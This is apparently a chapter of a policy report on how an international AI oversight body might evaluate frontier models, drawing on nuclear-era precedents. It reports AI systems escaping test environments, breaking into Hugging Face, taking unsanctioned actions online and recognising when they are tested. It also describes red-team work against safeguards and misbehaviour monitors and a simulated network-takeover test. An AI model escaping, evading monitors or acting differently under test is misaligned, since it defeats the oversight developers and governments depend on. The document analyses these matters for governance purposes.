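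Governments could require companies to give the body a fixed share of their compute instead of money. One per cent of what the five laboratories used at the end of 2025 would have equalled about 61,000 H100s, or eleven times the capacity of Isambard-AI. The arrangement suits testing well, because the model would not have to leave the company's building. It suits the body's own research less well, because the company might be able to see what the researchers were running and so learn what worried them.

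Countries could also pool their national machines. This can be slow even among countries with a common budget and parliament, as the gigafactories show. Nine EU member states pledged nothing, including the Netherlands, whose government said its budget had no room, and the tender spreads the sites over at least seven countries. Scattered machines are also poorly suited to a single large training run, which works best with all its chips in one place. They would work well enough for testing and thousands of smaller experiments, but the body would have to compete with universities and paying customers for time on them.

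Keeping up would cost the body very little if governments restricted everyone else's AI development, as plans for a joint laboratory or a treaty halt propose. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest legal training run would cost between about $1 million and $6 million in rented computing. The body could afford dozens of such runs, though it would have to spend heavily on checking that nobody else exceeded the limit.

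## Testing companies' models instead of building rival ones

An agency needs access to a company's model to test it, and until recently the company alone decided whether to allow that. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI institute test their models before and after release, but the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Since then the companies have let outsiders see more, and the European Union has given its officials a legal right to demand access.

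### Tests before release

Companies usually give testers access to an unreleased model through an API, which lets them set the model tasks and read its answers but doesn't give them its files. METR, a non-profit organization in California that measures what AI systems can do, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 this way in September 2026. It had access for ten business days and used five tasks, one of which was to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget (METR 2026). METR took no payment, and it drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR gave final approval. The terms had been stricter ten months earlier, when METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

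Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited access, information and time often weaken outside testers' results. Ten days, for example, is a short time to look for an ability that nobody has seen before.

Testers also need to see the model without its safeguards. A released model is trained to refuse many dangerous requests, and separate programs block some as well. A tester cannot learn from a refusal whether the model could have done the task, and someone who steals the model or keeps trying may get past the safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British institute versions with some protections removed, let its testers switch individual safeguards on and off, and let them read the reasoning of the program that monitors for misuse.

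### What the tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute's best-known test puts a model inside a simulated company network and tells it to take control. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt is limited to a set number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 reached about 16. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

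Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that it could take over a well-defended company's network. The test still gave the British government a measurement of the danger within days of Anthropic's announcement. The difference between 9.8 and 16 steps shows that testers with less money could underrate a model because they cannot afford to run it for long enough.

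The institutes have also tried to get past the models' safeguards. By December 2025 the British institute had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested. For biological weapons questions, though, its experts needed about ten minutes to break through one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The American institute found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. None of this work required the testers to train a frontier model.

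### Evaluators inside the companies

A test before release cannot show how a company trained the model, what stronger models it uses internally, or whether it follows its own safety rules. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had asked in an open letter that embedded assessors have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

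The arrangement with METR, announced in mid-October, comes closer to the promise. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk team uses. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Newer evaluators get less freedom, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

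These terms followed hard bargaining. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval over whole reports.

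OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with four organizations.

| Assessor | Subject at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether monitoring would catch them | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
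| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; nothing public about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, may speak to only some of the staff, and are not tasked with checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

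Employees may also be afraid to talk openly to the new assessors. That autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, but either way the dismissals may make other employees more careful.

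### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows what deeper access can produce. Anthropic plans to strengthen its security and monitoring once its models help it make two years' progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, it said it did not believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to check.

METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal test scores and training data and interviewing its staff. Its report, published on 5 November, found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure comes from informal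 polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the test scores are better evidence.

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing colleagues' research, thought Anthropic's threshold appeared to have been crossed already. An outsider with only the released models would probably have missed the speed-up. The scores include three unreleased models, and Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the faster pace is clear only when they are counted. He also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

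However, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version, including much of the evidence METR had found most convincing, so everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement. An international body in METR's position would have to ask governments to act on findings it could not fully explain to them.

Smaller studies have also found faults. According to its list of publications, METR took part in three-week attempts to get past Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal systems for detecting misbehaving AI agents, and found new weaknesses at both companies. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the text.

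### The European Union's legal powers

METR works inside Anthropic with the company's agreement, but the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers to investigate makers of general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. The Office first requests information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly sales.

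Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first requests on 29 August, some of them about safety, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. On 6 November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments that summer. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents, but Brussels had learned of some from the press and lacked an overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. A right to demand documents does little to uncover problems that the company has not noticed.

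It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists doubt the Act applies, whereas a Commission official argued that it can if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. The EU's powers are therefore least certain over the unreleased models that METR found most revealing. So far the Commission has only sent requests for information, but it may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

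The EU's legal powers have not yet given it much hands-on experience with companies' models. In May 2026 Commission officials had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos and still had no access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British institute, which cannot compel companies to cooperate, had already tested it. The Commission's powers over model makers had not yet taken effect, but the companies had also worked with the British testers for two years.

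### When the tests run out

METR's main measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR hires people to do each task and records how long they take. It then sets a model the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. To estimate h reliably, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than h. If a model completes nearly everything in the suite, many values of h fit the results about equally well.

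In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or longer and only five would take 16 hours or more. Its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from about 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI explained in April. METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It could still tell that the newest models were better than the old ones, but not by how much.

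In November METR published a new version of its task suite with far longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new suite can measure more capable models, but it will still have an upper limit. On METR's original plot the time horizon doubled every four months, and at that rate making tasks eight times as long keeps a suite useful for one more year. Longer tasks also take longer to prepare, because somebody has to do them or at least estimate how long they would take. AI cannot yet take over writing the tests. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

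### Models that recognize a test

Tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do, assume that it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model's output mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo thought it could conclude little without much more work. METR had a similar worry about Anthropic's own alignment tests of that model, according to PulseAugur's automated summary, *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

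If a company shares a model's reasoning, testers can read it to see whether the model suspects a test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning early in 2026. But a model may suspect a test without writing that down. Records of the model's work inside the company are better evidence, because the model was doing real jobs. One of Apollo's tasks at OpenAI is to look for attempts at subversion in that work. Embedded evaluators have a clear advantage in this respect over testers with only API access.

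### Access that Washington can stop

In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to stop giving the British institute new models before release. It argued that the developers were American and that the United States should check their systems first. The companies did not object, according to a Politico report relayed by Kommersant, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1.

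The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision, and Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, who had lobbied for the reversal, announced it the next day. When Bloomberg asked how long it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

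The block lasted about two weeks and probably did little damage. But Britain lost access because of a request without legal backing, even though it is a close American ally and has the best-funded public testing body in the world. An international body with Chinese or Russian members would have much less influence in Washington. A treaty could oblige governments not to interfere, though the United States would have to sign it.

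### National institutes as a shared staff

An international body could use the national institutes instead of hiring its own testers. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Commission set up a network of their AI institutes, whose members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. The institutes have run joint exercises, partly to learn whether they get the same result from the same test, since small differences in set-up can change a model's score. The first exercise tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, and later ones covered AI agents and languages other than English.

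With a small secretariat, the network could work much like the chemical weapons laboratories. For each new model, the secretariat would pick institutes in two or three countries, give them the same tests and compare their reports. It could also call on non-profits such as METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, not much less than the British institute's yearly budget.

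The secretariat could not give laboratories access to unreleased models as freely as the OPCW sends them soil samples, because each company decides who may use its model. Few institutes besides the British and American ones have regular early access, and their agreements are with individual companies, which would have to agree before the results were shared more widely. China is not a member of the network, although Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. The secretariat could start with open-weight models, which it can test without a company's consent. This would give the less experienced institutes practice on models close to the frontier.

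### Looking for what nobody has heard of

Deep access addresses the 1946 consultants' fear of an unknown method more directly than the overseer's own laboratory would, because an evaluator working inside a company can hear about a discovery from the people who made it. METR learned about three unreleased models and an unexpected acceleration in 11 weeks, without building comparable models itself.

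Tests through an API do much less, because they cover only what the testers thought to check. The British institute can measure how well a model attacks networks because somebody foresaw that danger and spent months building a network to attack. Even METR's team at Anthropic is not allowed to ask staff about the models' architecture, which is one of the places where a new principle would appear first. This restriction protects the company's most valuable secret, but it leaves a gap where the consultants would have wanted the inspectors to look.

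Access to cooperative companies also does not help an overseer find a laboratory that hides a training run from its government, because that laboratory will not let evaluators in. The overseer would have to find the run by other means, and would then need enough general knowledge of the field to understand it.

How much auditors learn from access also depends on their skill. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the records they first received and got a more complete set only on the last visit. Auditors who had never worked with such agents might have accepted the first set.

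## How an overseer's own research could spread or speed up dangerous capabilities

Evaluators who work inside an AI company learn things its competitors and several governments would like to know. An international body with its own laboratory would learn more, and some of that knowledge might leak. Its research could also do harm without a leak, by pushing companies to go faster, by improving the models it was meant only to study, or through an accident in a test. Acheson's committee had to weigh the danger of leaks in 1946, because its plan for international control of atomic energy asked the United States to give away extremely valuable military knowledge.

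### What early disclosure might have cost

Acheson's committee thought that the first release of secrets, which UN delegates needed to judge the plan, might save a well-equipped country as much as a year. In the letter it sent with the report by Barnard and colleagues, the committee added that a country working much more slowly would save no appreciable time.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that nobody could reliably estimate how much time another country would save in building a bomb if it had the theory, because that depended on what the country already knew and planned. In its section on the transition, the report guesses that the saving might be a year or so, or nothing significant. A government that had the theory could drop methods that did not work, settle designs that depended on the theory, and work on several steps at once instead of one after another. It would still have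 needed many years of industrial effort to produce a bomb.

The plan limited the damage by releasing knowledge only when the Authority needed it for its next job. To see what the first release would involve, the consultants used a report of December 1945 in which seven Manhattan Project scientists had sorted the project's secrets into three classes. The scientists wanted to release the first class at once, the second eventually, and the third, which dealt with making weapons and running the plants, only under effective international control. The consultants found that delegates would need some of the first class, about a third of the second and none of the third. The United States would therefore have released early what its own scientists advised it to release anyway. Oppenheimer belonged to both groups, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

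Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before any official disclosure, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was close to a copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. If a nearly complete design saved only that much, general theory would probably have saved less than the committee feared.

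An AI body could also learn in stages, starting with companies' test results, then questioning their models through an API, and studying the models' internals only once it had secure premises. These stages would be harder to keep apart than the ones planned in 1946. Knowledge of how to make a bomb was spread among thousands of people at several plants, whereas someone who stole a model's files could use the model without knowing how to train one.

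### Plants in many countries as insurance

The consultants also worried that a government might seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The organization chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes that the charter include a plan for distributing plants and stockpiles among countries so that none would gain an advantage by seizing its share. The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend a plant against the host country's army, and thought a UN guard could be little more than a token. They relied instead on other countries having similar plants on their own territory.

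This protection depended on how long a government would need after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war, which the consultants estimated at a year or more. The seizure would warn other countries, and they could use that time to prepare. To lengthen the delay, the Authority would keep its stocks small and, where it could, denature them or leave them too dilute for bombs. The plutonium reactors would be distributed among countries on strategic grounds, though each host could choose the site and how to use the power.

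The United States would have kept its lead for a while, because its plants at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos would have stayed where they were during the transition. That would have left the country in a strong position if the plan collapsed early. Acheson's committee added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs as soon as the Authority opened, and that the government would decide when to stop.

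The safeguard would have put enrichment plants and plutonium reactors in countries that had none, along with people trained to run them. If the Authority had broken up after ten years, several governments would have been about a year away from a bomb. The consultants accepted this risk because they expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years anyway, and they thought an even spread of plants was safer than secret national programmes.

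The same insurance would work badly for AI, because a government that seized a data centre with a frontier model's files could run the model the same day. The other members could match it only if the body had already given them copies, and each copy would be another target for theft. A thief can also copy files without removing them, so the other members might get no warning.

### Whether nuclear aid spread the bomb

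Governments spread civil nuclear technology after 1953, and the IAEA contributed through its technical cooperation programme, which supplies training, equipment and experts. Political scientists still disagree about whether this helped countries get nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to finish them, especially if they faced a security threat. He found the effect even for help that looked innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's programme, the most widely available source of help, because earlier studies had overlooked it. They linked the Agency's aid on the nuclear fuel cycle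 to weapons programmes.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, doubted that power stations have this effect. He compared countries with and without power reactors between 1954 and 2000, and looked at how many of the countries that had tried to build a bomb up to the present succeeded.

| Outcome | Without a power reactor | With a power reactor |
|---|---|---|
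| Started a weapons programme, per year (reactor operating) | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| Started a weapons programme, per year (reactor operating or under construction) | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Built a bomb, of countries that tried | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to build both reactors and bombs, which may explain the apparent link between the two in the second row of the table. After Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times as high in countries with a reactor finished or under construction, a difference that was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller thinks power stations also create political obstacles to a bomb. They bring in foreign suppliers and inspectors and attract the attention of intelligence agencies, so a secret programme is easier to detect.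 A country that relies on imported reactors and fuel also has more to lose from sanctions.

Miller tested the effect of nuclear power programmes, not nuclear aid in general, so his result does not refute Fuhrmann's. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power and never began to build a power reactor. Both studies rest on very few events. Miller's percentages imply that only 15 weapons programmes started in the whole period, four of them in countries with a reactor finished or under construction. One of the four was Iran, whose power programme was dormant at the time. Without Iran, even the raw difference is no longer close to significant. Miller's comparison of success rates depends heavily on North Korea. If he had counted its reactors as a power programme, the success rate would have been 50 per cent for countries with such programmes and 29 per cent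 for the others.

This fragility is common in the field. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 supposed causes of proliferation and found that only a minority explained much, and even fewer helped predict it. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, a reply, accepted his criticism but argued that most experts already knew it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers have to guess when each began and ended, and changing a few dates can alter a study's conclusion.

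Hymans (2011) argued that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons, for example if its best scientists use their foreign training to get jobs abroad. According to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons*, Iraq's weapons scientists compiled reading lists from the IAEA's index of nuclear literature but avoided ordering the documents from the IAEA. One of them, Khidhir Hamza, explained that if you went through the agency, "you might get asked questions."

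The studies measured aid to governments, not research that an overseer does for its own use. None of them links the IAEA's detection work to the spread of nuclear weapons. They are better evidence against having an overseer also share technology, as the proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would, than against letting it do its own research.

### Joining the race

A body that had to stay ahead of AI companies would compete with them for researchers and chips, and they would learn from its successes which methods work. Anthropic's founders, for comparison, left OpenAI to set up a company centred on safety, and argued that safety research needed access to the most capable models. In 2023 the company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Two years later it was one of the industry's largest users of compute, and rivals were trying to match its models. An international laboratory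 would have no investors pressing it to grow, but governments also like their laboratories to be ahead.

A body that could not keep up with the leading companies would do less to spread or speed up dangerous capabilities. With $1 billion a year, it would trail the leading company by more than a year, too far behind to advance the frontier. The main exception is research on efficiency. A small team with little compute can sometimes find a more efficient way to train models, and if the body published one, the companies with the most chips would gain the most from it.

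The danger would be smaller if the body were the only lawful developer. With every national weapons laboratory closed, the Authority proposed in 1946 could have safely stayed idle for a decade, as Oppenheimer thought possible. After the plan failed, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could safely wait that long. In October 1949, weeks after Washington learned of the first Soviet bomb, a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered the work to go ahead. A sole laboratory with no known rival could have followed the scientists' advice more easily.

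A monopoly could also speed up development before it began, because companies that knew a ban was coming would have a reason to finish their largest training runs first. In 1958, as they prepared to suspend nuclear testing that autumn, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union exploded about twice as many bombs as in the year before. After the ban took effect, the laboratory might still hurry for fear of a hidden competitor, since it could not prove that none existed.

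### When safety research improves the product

An overseer that did only safety research could still help make AI more capable. The best-known example of safety research having this effect is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind described a way to teach an AI system a goal that is hard to write down. People compare two examples of the system's behaviour and choose the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the system is trained to earn high scores from that program. Christiano and several of his co-authors intended the method to make AI safer by getting it to do what people wanted.

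It also made language models much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method, and its success drew far more money into AI.

Christiano defended the work in an essay in early 2023. He thought companies would soon have found something similar, since the method is fairly simple. He also argued that holding it back would have hidden what models could already do, delaying progress and making it more abrupt. The method was also a step towards solving harder problems, such as how to supervise a model whose answers people cannot judge. These are good reasons to think the harm was modest, but they depend on competition. An international body working under a treaty that limited everyone else could not assume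 that others would soon make the same discovery.

Testing research usually has smaller by-products. When testers find a weakness and the company repairs it, the product becomes a little more reliable but not much more dangerous. If the test tasks leak, a company can also train its next model to do well on them.

Knowledge used to prevent harm can also be used to cause it. In 2021 a small American company that used AI to steer drug research away from poisonous molecules changed the program so that it looked for them. In less than six hours the program generated about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and others that resembled known weapons. The company did this while preparing a talk for a conference on threats from new science, organized by the Swiss laboratory at Spiez. It never made any of the molecules, many of the predictions may have been wrong,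 and it withheld some details when it published the result. An international body studying AI risks could easily produce a similar list, and would have to decide who was allowed to see it.

### Accidents during testing

To find out what a model can do, testers have to give it tools, time and few restrictions, often with its safeguards switched off. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet during 122 test runs, though one run may account for several. Trivial and serious actions count equally in this total, so it does not measure harm. But the institute has as much experience of these tests as any public body, so a new international body should expect similar accidents.

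One reply is that the models exist whether or not the overseer tests them. The companies run them far more often, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own evaluations. It may be better to learn in a supervised test than after release that a model will go beyond its instructions. The institute also reported its own accidents, so other testers can try to avoid them. But if several institutes each tested the same model without safeguards, there would be more chances for an accident, so they would do better to divide the riskiest tests among themselves.

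Smallpox shows how a research accident can lead to tighter control. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in the building where she worked at the University of Birmingham. The last natural case had occurred in Somalia a year earlier. Other laboratories then destroyed or handed over their stocks, and since the mid-1980s only two, one American and one Russian, have officially kept the live virus. A World Health Organization committee reviews their research proposals, and the organization's inspectors visit both sites. Having fewer laboratories reduces the risk of an accident, but two rival governments now hold the virus, and both would have to agree to destroy it.

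### Theft from a shared project

Thieves took some of the most damaging nuclear secrets from a peaceful project shared by several governments. West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain set up the company Urenco by treaty to enrich uranium for power stations with gas centrifuges. In May 1972 A. Q. Khan, whose network later supplied Libya, took a job with a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week.

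Khan later took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes that agents of both Pakistan and Iraq stole Urenco's technology in the 1970s and 1980s for secret nuclear programmes. According to diplomats quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*, centrifuge equipment in Libya was clearly based on the designs of Urenco's Dutch and German partners, and inspectors had earlier found a large programme in Iran based on Urenco designs. Each partner and each of its suppliers added another place from which the technology could be stolen.

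Spies also target the inspectors. In April 2018, the month the OPCW reported on the Salisbury poison, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers near its headquarters. Their car carried equipment for breaking into wireless networks. Russia was an OPCW member and sat on its Executive Council. An AI body that kept copies of frontier models would have to protect them from its own member states, a problem AI companies do not have.

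### Who would control the strongest model

If the body were the only lawful developer, whoever directed its laboratory could gain unusual power by using its models, without stealing anything. The 1946 consultants also worried about too much central authority. They wanted a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, to examine the Authority's budget and investigate its work, as committees of Congress do with American agencies.

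Oversight by a committee would have been a reasonable check on an organization that produced uranium, because governments could count the uranium and nobody could use it quickly. The director of an AI laboratory could misuse a model between committee meetings, and the committee might not be able to tell from the records. A laboratory that worked beside the companies would pose less of this danger, since no single organization would have the only frontier model, but it would add to the race among them.

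### Safeguards

A narrow research remit would probably reduce risk the most. If the body studied only testing, verification and how to detect hidden training, it would have no reason to train frontier models, and there would be less to steal. Members could also limit the compute its researchers may use for any one training run, which is easier to check than the purpose of their work. But the body would then know less about how new abilities arise. Members would also have to enforce the remit against their own interests, which the IAEA found difficult. When its board cancelled or suspended some of its technical projects in Iran, several developing countries complained that it was using the programme as a political tool, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*.

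Secure buildings protect only what the body keeps in them. It could avoid holding model files by testing models on the companies' premises, but then the companies would know what it was looking for. If it did keep files, it would need vetted staff and computers cut off from outside networks, which would slow the work and put off some researchers. These measures would also reduce accidents, since a model without internet access can't attack anyone online.

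The consultants of 1946 warned that if the United States released information too cautiously, the Authority might never come into being, and they expected no secrets about atomic energy to remain once the plan was in full operation. An AI body could not publish everything, because many of its findings would be instructions for misuse. It could still follow the practice of software security researchers, who tell a product's maker about a flaw and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. This works when the maker can repair the flaw, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

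Shared control would make it harder for one government or director to misuse the body's models. Its engineers could encrypt the model files so that opening them required keys from several countries. But any member with a key could then block legitimate safety work by withholding it. The encryption also wouldn't protect the files while a model was running, because on ordinary chips a running model has to sit unencrypted in memory, and those chips would be on some country's territory. Engineers are developing chips that encrypt the memory too, but a host government with plenty of time and physical possession of the machines might still extract the files.
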